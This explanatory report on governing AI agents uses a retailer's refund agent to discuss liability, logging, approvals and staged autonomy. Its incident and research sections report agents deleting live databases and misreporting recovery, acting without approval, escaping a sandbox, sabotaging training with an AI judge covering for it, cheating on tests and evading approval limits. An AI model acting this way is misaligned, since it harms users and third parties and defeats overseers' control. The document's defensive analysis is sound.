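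A regional court in Munich, Germany, held Google directly liable on 28 May 2026 for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that the court granted an interim injunction to a publisher that the summaries had wrongly described as running subscription scams. The court found that the system had confused the claimants with other companies, much as the refund agent confused two customers. The ruling may not last, since Google planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

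In the United States, the general question remained open in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat agents as independent actors. This suggests that the commission won't accept "the agent did it" as a defense, but Ferguson's position isn't a court ruling.

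### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union is about to change its rules on defective products. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* dates the rules to 1985 and their update to 2024. The updated rules, in Directive 2024/2853, treat software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

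Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Some states will not be ready. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait to rely on it.

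A company that sells an agent under its own brand can be liable under these rules even if another company built it. Januschewsky notes that a manufacturer can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates for as long as it controls the software. These rules affect platform providers more than the retailer, which uses its refund agent but doesn't sell it.

The directive also wouldn't help with the wrong refund for the lamp. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive covers harm to people, not lost money. The leaked address probably falls outside it too, and the stranger would do better to rely on data protection law. The directive would be more likely to apply if an agent told a customer that a scorched lamp was safe to use, and the lamp then started a fire that injured somebody.

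Under one provision, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to do so. This makes logs more valuable, because a platform provider that never kept the evidence could be in a weaker position than one whose logs show an ordinary mistake.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it. Interviewed for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies involved. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back. For now, claims over money lost to an agent depend mostly on national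 contract, consumer and negligence law.

### What contracts can change

A contract between the retailer and its platform provider determines which of them ultimately bears a loss, but not what the retailer owes the customer, who never signed it.

Suppose a fault in the platform causes forty mix-ups like the lamp refund, and the retailer spends $12,000 on overpayments, compensation and staff time. Its contract with the provider limits the provider's liability to one month's fees, or $2,000. The retailer can recover $2,000 and bears the other $10,000, although the provider caused the fault. Without the limit, the retailer might recover everything, but it would still have to pay the customers first and then prove its case against the provider with logs that show where the fault began.

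IMDA advises deployers to settle in the contract who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. If the contract leaves gaps, it advises them to reconsider whether they can accept the risk. This advice is more useful before signing than after. A small retailer that can't negotiate a large provider's standard terms may have to give the agent less to do instead, for example by keeping its refund limit at $20.

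Companies can also try to shift losses onto the customer. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses its AI agent causes. How far such a term holds depends on the client and the country, and consumer law often restricts it. The new EU directive bars companies from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person under its rules. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada relied on its terms but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part, so the tribunal rejected the defence without having to decide whether the terms were fair.

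Insurance could spread some of the cost, but Bengio and colleagues think methods for pricing agents' failures and attributing responsibility for them are still at an early stage. The retailer should probably ask its insurer in writing whether its existing policy covers an agent's mistakes.

### Does a human approver make the process accountable?

Companies often answer worries about agents by promising that a person approves everything. Suppose the retailer does this for all its refunds, of which there are 2,000 a day. A proper look at the order, the complaint and the photo takes two minutes:

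2,000 refunds × 2 minutes = 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours a day

That would take more than eight people working eight-hour shifts without a break, which removes much of the reason for having the agent. If the retailer gives the whole job to one person, that person has about 14 seconds per refund. The log will show that person's name beside 2,000 approvals, but they will have checked almost none of the orders.

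When one of those refunds goes wrong, it is easy to blame the clerk whose name is in the log. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes this pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The log is accurate, since the clerk did approve the refund, but whoever decided that the clerk would have 14 seconds had the duty to prevent the error and should have to explain it.

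More time helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has worked well before. If the agent's last 300 requests were all correct, the clerk has learned that checking closely finds nothing and will probably check the next one less closely. A better agent can therefore make human review worse. Bengio and colleagues report that both Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, have identified approval fatigue as a weakness. They also cite a prediction from Google DeepMind that attackers will exploit it by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

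Evidence on what people do in practice is more mixed. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has measured how people supervise agents in use. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary of the results, experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often, but also interrupt them more often. The agents stop to check with the user more often as tasks become more complex. Experienced users seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step, which may well be a better use of their attention and doesn't look like simple carelessness.

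The finding may not carry over to refunds. A programmer can often interrupt a coding agent halfway through and undo its changes, but a refund takes only a second, and nobody can unsend an email containing a stranger's address. Actions like these have to be checked before the agent takes them.

### Measuring whether approvals work

IMDA suggests tracking how often approvers reject or change a request and how long they take. A very low rejection rate may mean they approve everything automatically, and very short response times may be a sign of fatigue or too much trust. IMDA also recommends looking for approvers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues', and training approvers to recognise common failures.

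Rejection rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many requests were wrong. If 1% of requests are wrong, a perfect approver rejects only 1%, which looks suspiciously low. Over 100 requests, there is about a 37% chance that none is wrong (0.99^100), so even a perfect approver would often have nothing to reject. For a clearer answer, the retailer might mix 50 deliberately wrong requests into a month's approvals and block them from being paid. If the approvers catch 45, the approval step works fairly well. If they catch 10, the retailer shouldn't tell anyone that a person checks its refunds.

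People can give each case proper attention when they have fewer to review. If software ranks the day's refunds by risk and people review only the top 5%, they have 100 refunds to check, which takes three hours and 20 minutes. One person can do that with time left to ask questions. IMDA suggests requiring a written reason for high-risk decisions, and an extra minute per case for this would bring the total to five hours.

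The result then depends on the ranking. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 refunds are wrong. A random 5% would contain one on average. If the ranking moved half of the wrong refunds into the top 5%, the reviewer would see ten, and the other ten would be among the 1,900 that nobody looks at. Automatic checks would catch only some of those.

No approver can answer for those 1,900 refunds. The refunds manager should, because the manager chose the 5% threshold and accepted the errors it would miss. The log should record that decision and the reasons for it.

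## Which mechanisms must exist before an agent's first real action?

The refunds manager can leave some of the mechanisms described so far until after the agent launches. To decide which, the manager can imagine launching the agent on 1 March without a particular mechanism and adding it on 1 April. If the retailer could then make good whatever it lost in March, the mechanism can wait. Otherwise, it has to exist before the agent's first real action, which is the first time the agent touches a real customer's money, messages or records.

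### Applying the test

Logging and log protection must both exist before the agent's first real action. Suppose the agent paid 1,000 refunds in March without a log. The payment service still lists every payment, so the retailer can compare each amount with the order price and find the overpayments. But it can't find out which record the agent read before paying. If the mail server deletes messages after two weeks, nobody can tell which customers received someone else's address in early March. If the agent did keep a log in March, but the retailer didn't add a hash chain until 1 April, the chain would preserve any false entry made before then.

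Shared identities also fail this test. If the agent used the support team's account in March, its refunds are mixed with the staff's. Giving the agent its own credential in April separates only the refunds made from then on.

Irreversible actions are the clearest failure. Narrowing the agent's permissions in April doesn't recall an email it sent in March, and a backup made in April doesn't contain a record it deleted in March. Payments are easier to correct, because the retailer can either ask a customer to return $55 or write it off. The test is therefore stricter for the agent's email tool than for its payment tool, although most deployers would probably worry more about the payments.

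Dashboards and better reports can be added later, because a dashboard built in April can display March if the March log is complete. Anomaly detection, software that flags unusual patterns, can also be added later for this agent, but with more risk. If the retailer ran it over the March log, it might find forty customers who received the wrong details. Running it from the start might have caught the problem after the first customer. The retailer can tolerate that delay only if it has limited how much harm the agent can do in a month. An agent that can delete medical records could do permanent damage in a single day if no one noticed, so it would need live detection before its first real action.

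It is harder to say whether the accountable owner must be named before the agent's first action. An owner named in April can still apologise for what the agent did in March and organise the repairs. But in March nobody had the duty to watch the agent, and nobody had decided that $100 was an acceptable limit. Holding someone accountable for decisions they never made is likely to make them a scapegoat. Naming an owner on time takes almost no effort, so there is no reason to wait.

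Taken literally, the test would require nearly every safeguard before the first action, because a check added in April is too late for a bug it would have caught in February. Narrow permissions shorten the list. If the agent can pay out at most $2,000 a day and can write only to the customer who complained, the retailer can manage for a few weeks without most other safeguards. An agent with wider permissions needs more of them on the first day.

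### The starting set for the refund agent

That leaves five mechanisms. The last column gives a check that the retailer can run with invented orders before launch.

| Mechanism | Minimum form | Check before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Own identity | A short-lived credential that no person or other program uses | Make a test refund and confirm that the payment service's record names the agent |
| Narrow permissions | Orders of the logged-in customer only; refunds up to the price paid, $100 each and $2,000 a day; emails only to that customer; staff approval above $100 | Request $101, then another customer's order, by calling the tools directly; both requests must fail |
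| Protected log | An entry for every payment, email, approval, refusal and change of limits, with its full input and source, in storage the agent can't change and with a copy outside the team | Disconnect the log and confirm that payments stop |
| Accountable owner | The refunds manager and a deputy, who have accepted the limits in writing | Phone the deputy on a Sunday and ask for a pause |
| Tested stop and reversal | A switch outside the agent that blocks its payments and emails; a ten-minute hold on emails; a procedure for recovering overpayments | Stop the agent halfway through a refund, and cancel a held email |

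The checks call the tools directly because the limits have to hold whatever the model writes.

The log can leave out the model's drafts if no policy depends on them. The retailer can't recover unlogged drafts later, so it might keep more than it needs during the first weeks and delete the surplus on a schedule.

A stop switch also has to reach any sub-agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes sub-agents that keep running after someone terminates the agent that started them. It recommends that parent agents pass on the shutdown signal and that every sub-agent have a time limit in case the signal doesn't arrive. For the refund agent, the mail system should also refuse new messages once someone presses the switch.

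Engineers use "rollback" to mean both restoring an earlier version of a system and undoing an action the system took. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend versioning and rollback so that an operator can return a system to known-good behaviour. This would let the retailer restore last Tuesday's prompt, but it wouldn't recover the $85 or the stranger's address. Each tool needs its own way to undo actions. For email, the retailer can use the ten-minute hold, since few customers will mind receiving a confirmation ten minutes late.

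### How the starting set compares with published lists

An appendix to the six-agency guidance lists security prerequisites that organisations should meet before they implement agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department in August 2026, sorts controls by what they do. Foundational controls provide infrastructure that other controls depend on, prevention controls make a failure less likely, and recovery controls limit the damage once a failure has begun.

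| Mechanism | Agencies' Appendix A | Elsewhere in the agencies' guidance | *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own identity | Strong authentication and expiring credentials | A separate cryptographic identity for each agent | Foundational |
| Narrow permissions | Yes | Yes, at several stages | Mostly prevention |
| Protected log | No | Logging by default, and no write access to logs for agents | Logging is foundational |
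| Accountable owner | No | Defined risk ownership and clearly assigned responsibility | Prevention |
| Stop and reversal | Only tested incident response plans | Interruption during a task and reversibility after it | Recovery |

The most important difference is that Appendix A omits logging. The agencies want logging by default, but they say so in a part of the guidance meant mainly for developers and vendors. A retailer that worked only from the appendix could launch its agent with well-managed credentials but no record of what the agent did with them. The omission was probably unintentional, since the appendix is mostly general security practice and the agencies, in their conclusion, call explicit accountability, rigorous monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites".

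Appendix A also calls for measures that the starting set leaves out, such as encryption, threat modelling and checks on outside suppliers. The retailer needs these too. They protect the agent from attackers, as they would any other system that handles payments, but they don't show who authorised a refund.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* supports the starting set on identity and logging, and notes that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logging of the full chain of actions. But the paper's labels don't set an order of introduction, and it states that it prescribes no particular controls. A stop switch counts as recovery because people use it after something goes wrong, but it must already exist by then.

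DeBardeleben's list of seven controls is closer to the starting set. It includes minimal permissions, logs that nobody can alter, reversible operations and a way to stop the agent from outside. It omits a named owner, perhaps because the whole paper assumes that people and institutions carry the responsibility. DeBardeleben also wants proposed changes tried in a disposable environment first, which suits software changes better than refunds and isn't possible for an email to a real customer.

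### Four incidents

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a platform on which an AI agent writes and runs software. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" that should have ruled out any changes. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible. Lemkin later wrote, in a post that LatestLY reproduced, that the rollback had worked after all.

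Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and live databases, and was working on a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to NDTV, he also said the product had backups that users could restore with one click. If so, Lemkin had a way to restore the data, but believed the agent when it said he didn't.

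The companies and the press disagree more about the AWS disruption of December 2025. The Decoder relayed a Financial Times report that Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, had decided to delete and recreate a system, causing a 13-hour outage. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an agent fix a problem without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

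Amazon rejects this account. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and denies that a second event affected AWS. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon's version supports the case for narrow permissions at least as well as the newspaper's does, because a misconfigured role is a permissions failure.

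A coding agent used a token from an unrelated file to delete PocketOS's database. The deletion happened on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. It took about nine seconds and caused 30 hours of disruption, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says the company had created the token to manage domain names. In a passage quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, he adds that Railway, which hosted the database, gave no warning that the token could also delete live data.

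Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. Customers who deleted storage through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse it. The agent used the programming interface, where deletion took effect immediately and had no undo. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour window to that interface.

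The waiting-list case did less damage, but it harmed somebody who had no connection with the agent. A gym member called Andrew was fourth in line for a class and asked an AI agent whether it could move him to the top. In a reply that Schneier (2026) quotes from an ABC News report in *AI Genie in the Wild*, the agent said it had found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It had then tried removing the person in first place, and this had worked. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal and the agent couldn't reverse it.

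The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* adds that the removed person would have had to rejoin at the back, and that nobody appears to have told them. The company behind the booking software told ABC that it doesn't discuss specific security matters. Anthropic didn't respond to ABC's request for comment.

| Incident | What would probably have prevented it | What would have reduced the damage | What a better log would have added |
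|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No access from the development agent to the live database | A restore that the user had already practised | The commands the agent ran, in place of its own account |
| AWS | A narrower role or a second person's approval | Unclear from the public accounts | Possibly, whether the agent or an engineer chose the deletion |
| PocketOS | A token limited to domain names | A 48-hour undo window | Little, because Railway could already quote the request |
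| Waiting list | A check on who may cancel a reservation | A way to restore the person's place | Little, because the agent reported the removal itself |

Narrow permissions would probably have prevented all four incidents, and a log would have prevented none. This is only weak evidence that the log can be added later. These cases became well known because somebody noticed the harm quickly, as a company does when its database disappears. A retailer may never hear about an address sent to the wrong customer, so public incidents probably understate how much logging matters for agents whose mistakes are hard to notice. The incidents also provide little evidence about accountable owners, since the published accounts don't establish whether anyone held that role.

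The PocketOS case also shows that a narrow credential isn't enough if the agent can find a broader one, so the retailer should run the refund agent in an environment that contains no other credentials. In the waiting-list case, the missing check was in somebody else's software, which Andrew couldn't repair. A deployer in that position can still require approval for any action that affects a third party.

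### Do small pilots need less?

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* accepts that an organisation may reasonably choose fewer controls when the potential harm is minor. DeBardeleben similarly expects lighter controls for an assistant that only reads. Both are right. If the refund agent only drafts refunds, and a clerk checks each one and enters it in the payment system, the agent can't pay anyone. The retailer then mainly has to protect the customer data the agent reads.

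However, a pilot's size is a poor measure of the harm it can do. Lemkin's agent was part of an experiment and the PocketOS agent was working on a routine task in a test environment, but both could reach a live database.

A pilot with twenty customers can use a simpler version of each mechanism. The retailer could pay refunds from a separate account containing $500, which caps refund losses at that amount. The log could be a plain file that a separate program writes and copies elsewhere every hour. The owner could also be the person who stops the agent. The pilot still needs an email hold, because one message is enough to expose an address.

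Mistakes in a pilot can also outlast it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. If a refund pilot writes invented notes into customer records, staff may rely on them for years unless the records show which entries the agent wrote.

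The pilot's log is also the evidence the retailer will need when it decides whether to give the agent more authority.

### Does blocking bad actions make audit unnecessary?

Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, which checks tool calls before they run, blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. These results are encouraging, but investigation may still be needed.

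A perfect score on 48 attacks is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if the attacks were a random sample of real ones, a tool that misses one in twenty would have about a 9% chance of catching all 48 (0.95^48). The sample wasn't random, and some of the researchers behind the test also built the tool. If the agent later takes over all of the retailer's 2,000 refunds a day, with four tool calls each, a 1.2% false-alarm rate would interrupt 96 legitimate calls every day. Somebody has to find out why, which requires a record of what the software blocked.

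Nian and colleagues argue that a blocked action needs an explanation, an allowed action needs a trace, and a human override needs a record of who made it. The lamp refund illustrates why allowed actions need a trace. Software can block only what someone has thought to forbid, so it would have let the refund through, and only the audit showed that a price check was missing.

Blocking can also fail outright. DeBardeleben describes an internal OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 in which an agent escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days, which it couldn't have done without surviving records.

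The retailer can have both blocking and logging. Aegis writes its signed log entry as part of the same check that allows or blocks a call, so a deployer that sets up blocking also gets much of the log.

### Will better-aligned models solve the problem?

A better-aligned model would probably have asked Andrew before removing a stranger from the waiting list. In cases like this, better alignment may prevent more harm than any log.

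It helps less when the model lacks the information it needs. Nian and colleagues cite work that locates the harm in the gap between the authority an action uses and the authority the user granted, which the model can't see from the text it is given. The PocketOS token, for example, was valid, and a model couldn't tell from the string of characters that PocketOS intended it only for domain names. A cautious model might have stopped to ask, but a token that worked only for domain names would have made the question unnecessary.

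The OpenAI evaluation is more ambiguous evidence. DeBardeleben argues that the agent didn't turn against its task, because it was still pursuing the benchmark after the containment failed. But OpenAI had told it to attempt advanced attacks and had weakened its tendency to refuse, so the episode is weak evidence of how a well-aligned model would behave with ordinary instructions. Developers' treatment of their own models is more useful evidence. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported low levels of misaligned behaviour but still limited who could use Mythos, the less restricted of the two.

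The retailer also cannot assume that a second model will report the first one's misconduct. DeBardeleben cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. An AI judge reviewed the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection. A person could read the same record and reach a different conclusion.

Suppose better models cut the share of wrong refunds from 1% to 0.01%. If the agent handled all 2,000 daily refunds, errors would fall from 20 a day to about one every five days, or 73 a year. Those 73 customers would still want to know what happened. With so few errors, staff would have little reason to check the agent's work closely, so the log might be the only evidence of what went wrong.

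## What can be introduced in stages, and when is an agent ready for more authority?

Once the starting set of controls is working, the retailer can add the others it has planned, such as live anomaly detection and outside audits, in stages. It can also expand the agent's authority in stages, for example by raising the refund limit, but each control has to be working before the retailer grants the authority that depends on it.

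Suppose the retailer plans to raise the refund limit from $100 to $250 on 1 May and switch on anomaly detection at about the same time, but the detection software arrives two months late. If the retailer raises the limit on schedule, the agent spends two months paying larger refunds without the control that was supposed to justify them. If the retailer delays the increase until the software arrives, clerks keep approving those refunds, and the retailer loses only the time it hoped to save.

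A control counts as working when somebody has tested it. The retailer can't properly test every control before the agent has the authority that the control restrains. Invented orders are enough to test a price check, but anomaly detection needs real data. The retailer can first run anomaly detection on the smaller refunds and have it only send alerts, so that staff learn how often it is wrong before they rely on it.

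The rule applies to each permission separately, so a delay in the check for email is no reason to withhold permission to make payments. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for running agents inside companies, assigns a trust level to each skill rather than to the whole agent. On the same call, a sales agent can assess new customers freely but can only draft its side of a contract negotiation. Refunds above a threshold need approval, however well the agent performs other tasks.

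*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) ties an agent's autonomy to how much of its work automatic checks cover. By that measure, the refund agent is only partly ready to work independently, because no automatic check verifies whether a lamp really arrived broken.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

A vendor's demonstration might show the refund agent handling $400 refunds perfectly. That is evidence of capability, but the retailer still has to decide what to let the agent do.

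*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from ExxonMobil that rates an agent's capability and its permission separately, on five levels each. The capability levels range from a model that returns a result when somebody calls it to a system that could run an entire operation. The permission levels range from a person starting every task to an agent that acts within set policies without supervision. The company chooses a permission level no higher than the agent's capability level, based on the possible damage, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and how much accountability the company is willing to accept.

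ExxonMobil gives two deployed systems one level less autonomy than they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could plan and carry out the whole job, but a person supervises it because a bad repair can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but it only gives advice because a wrong decision about equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

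Each part of the first system rates lower than the whole. One part looks for gaps, another reads logs and another starts repairs, but together they can pursue a goal. A retailer that rates its refund agent and its email sub-agent separately could therefore underestimate what the two can do together.

IMDA also distinguishes between an agent's action-space (the actions its tools and permissions allow) and its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to act). Raising the refund limit for payments that a clerk still approves widens the action-space, while removing the clerk's approval increases autonomy. If the retailer makes both changes on the same day and errors rise, it won't know which one to reverse.

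Published scales of autonomy differ in length but mostly follow the same order, from giving advice, to acting with approval, to acting unsupervised. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), on agents that repair computer networks, adds a top level at which the agent refines its own procedures. The retailer should probably leave that level out, because an agent's record is a less reliable guide to its behavior once it has rewritten the procedures it followed.

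### A four-stage plan for the refund agent

A stage gate is a set of conditions an agent must meet before it receives more authority. The dollar amounts and thresholds below are judgements for a retailer of this size.

| Stage | The agent may | Controls that must already work | Gate to the next stage | Step back when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read only | Look up the customer's orders and show a clerk the one the complaint concerns | Own identity, narrow read access, protected log, named owner, stop switch | The right order in 300 cases; a log that matches the database's own records | Another customer's order appears: suspend access |
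| 2. Propose | Draft refunds and emails for a clerk to approve | Approval tied to the exact request; a record of each draft before the clerk changes it | At most one wrong refund in 475 checked drafts; no stranger's details in 3,000 draft emails | Clerks miss more than 5 of 50 planted errors, or a draft contains a stranger's details: return to read only |
| 3. Small limits | Pay up to $100 per refund and $2,000 a day; send confirmations after a ten-minute hold | Price and limit checks in the payment service, recipient checks in the mail system, a procedure for recovering money | No wrong refund in 3,000 checked payments; at most one in 475 drafts for refunds of $100 to $250; a test beside other agents | One leaked address: clerks approve emails again. Three wrong refunds among 100 checked: clerks approve payments again |
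| 4. Larger limits | Pay up to $250 per refund and $20,000 a day | Live anomaly detection, automatic reduction of authority, enough clerks to take work back | None; the limits lapse after 90 days unless the owner renews them | The same errors in one product category: clerks take that category back |

The agent loses its authority to propose payments when the clerks miss too many planted errors, even if its drafts are no worse than before. That authority depended on the clerks' review, which has stopped working.

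While the agent pays small refunds on its own, it keeps drafting the larger ones for clerks. Those drafts are the best evidence for the next stage, because the agent's record on $30 lamps is weak evidence of how well it would refund $240 coffee machines. Expensive goods may attract more fraud, and their orders may involve discounts or part-payments that the agent has rarely handled.

The refunds manager approves each increase in writing. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for graduated autonomy, likewise requires evidence and a recorded human authorisation for nearly every promotion, and the agent can never promote itself. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend phased deployment, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's authority. But they also advise keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and that advice still applies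 to an agent with a clean record.

### How many clean cases does a gate need?

Suppose an agent gets a share *p* of its cases wrong and the cases are independent. The chance that *n* cases in a row are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*.

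| Clean cases | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that an agent with a 1% failure rate produces this run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 90% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically none |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that ten good refunds in a row can't rule out a failure rate of about one in four. Even a hundred successes are weak evidence. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) examined robot skills with 100-trial tests and calculated that a skill with a 1% rate of safety failures would have a 37% chance of passing. One skill that had no safety failures in its tests later had one in use.

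Requiring zero failures can also reject good agents. An agent that gets one refund in 500 wrong has a 55% chance of producing 300 clean cases. A gate that allows one failure in 475 cases supports roughly the same 1% upper bound on the failure rate, and this agent has a 75% chance of passing it. The gate of 3,000 clean payments is much harder, since an agent needs a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 to have a 74% chance of passing. That gate may be too strict, but an agent that passes it will pay perhaps 500 refunds a day, and a 1% failure rate would make five of them wrong.

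The retailer has to fix the number of cases before it starts counting. If it instead resets the counter after each failure and waits for 300 clean cases in a row, an agent that gets 1 in 100 wrong will pass after about 1,940 cases on average, which takes 13 days at 150 proposals a day. Testing many versions causes a similar problem. If engineers try ten prompts, each with a 1% failure rate, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes a 300-case gate by luck.

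*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method for choosing which answers an AI may release without review. Experts check answers from a pilot, and the method uses the results to test several release rules. Among the rules that pass, it picks the one that automates the most work. The organisation sets both the error rate it will tolerate among released answers and the acceptable chance of picking a rule that exceeds that rate. For the refund agent, one rule might release every refund that passes an automatic check with a high score. The experts have to check answers that the rule would actually release, because the agent could have a low error rate across all complaints but a high one among those answers.

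### What a clean record leaves out

The failure rate counts a $5 overpayment and a leaked address as one failure each. With 50 refunds a day, a 1% rate of $55 overpayments costs the retailer $27.50 a day, which it can probably afford, but a 1% rate of leaked addresses exposes someone's address every other day.

The retailer can't show that the second kind of failure is rare enough by counting clean emails. If it would accept one leak in ten years, it would need about thirty years of clean emails at the same volume to support that rate. It therefore has to rely on the mail system to fill in customers' details. The 3,000 draft emails in the plan only test whether this works.

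The retailer should also count serious failures separately. *Compile Once* reran four robot skills on 300 new layouts each, and all four succeeded 96% to 97% of the time. But their safety failure rates differed, with almost none in one group, about 1% in another and 3% to 4% in another.

The formula assumes independent cases. If forty customers complain about lamps from the same broken batch, the agent faces nearly the same problem forty times, so they provide much less evidence than forty different complaints. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, gives a similar warning about trials that share equipment or operators. The retailer could collect 300 proposals in two days but should spread them over several weeks and include gift cards, discounts and part-returns.

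Human review can hide errors too. Suppose the agent proposes 300 refunds and a clerk corrects eight. All 300 payments are then right, but the agent's failure rate was 2.7%. *Scan the Skill* points out that any record earned under supervision may be evidence about the reviewer more than the agent. The gate should therefore use the agent's drafts as they stood before the clerk corrected them. A second person should also work out some of the refunds without seeing the agent's answer, because a clerk who approves without checking will also produce a clean record.

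Changing an agent's model, prompt or tools makes its past record weaker evidence of how it will behave. Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026) note in *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* that a prompt or tool call that was reliable before a supplier's update may behave differently afterwards. There is no formula for how much of the old record still applies. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt probably changes little, but a new model could change almost everything.

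The retailer can keep a few hundred old complaints, including the awkward ones, and run each new version of the agent on them. Passing shows that the new version hasn't lost any ability the test covers, though the test will gradually become too easy if engineers keep adjusting the prompt to pass it. When a model change is planned, the new version can draft refunds alongside the old one before replacing it. If a supplier changes the model without warning, the agent should go back to only proposing refunds until somebody has checked it.

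### When a record earned alone fails in a team

Other agents can change an agent's behaviour even if the retailer doesn't modify the agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Most of the experiments used programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code to pass it, which its instructions forbade.

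Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents using the same model in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An agent could therefore pass a gate when tested alone but cheat when it later works in a team.

Catching cheats didn't fully stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating sometimes carried over to a new task. When agents moved to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. But when a new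 agent took over with only the first one's notes, most of that difference disappeared.

The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Choosing that model might help, but the ranking isn't settled, because Vaid also cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

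Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and tested only programming, so the percentages may not carry over to refunds, though the mechanism plausibly could. Suppose ten copies of the refund agent share notes on resolved complaints, and one copy splits a $140 refund into two payments of $70 to avoid the approval gate. If the payment service accepts both and the software marks the complaint "resolved", the other copies can read a successful example of evading the limit. Their errors would then cluster, and the rule of three would no longer apply.

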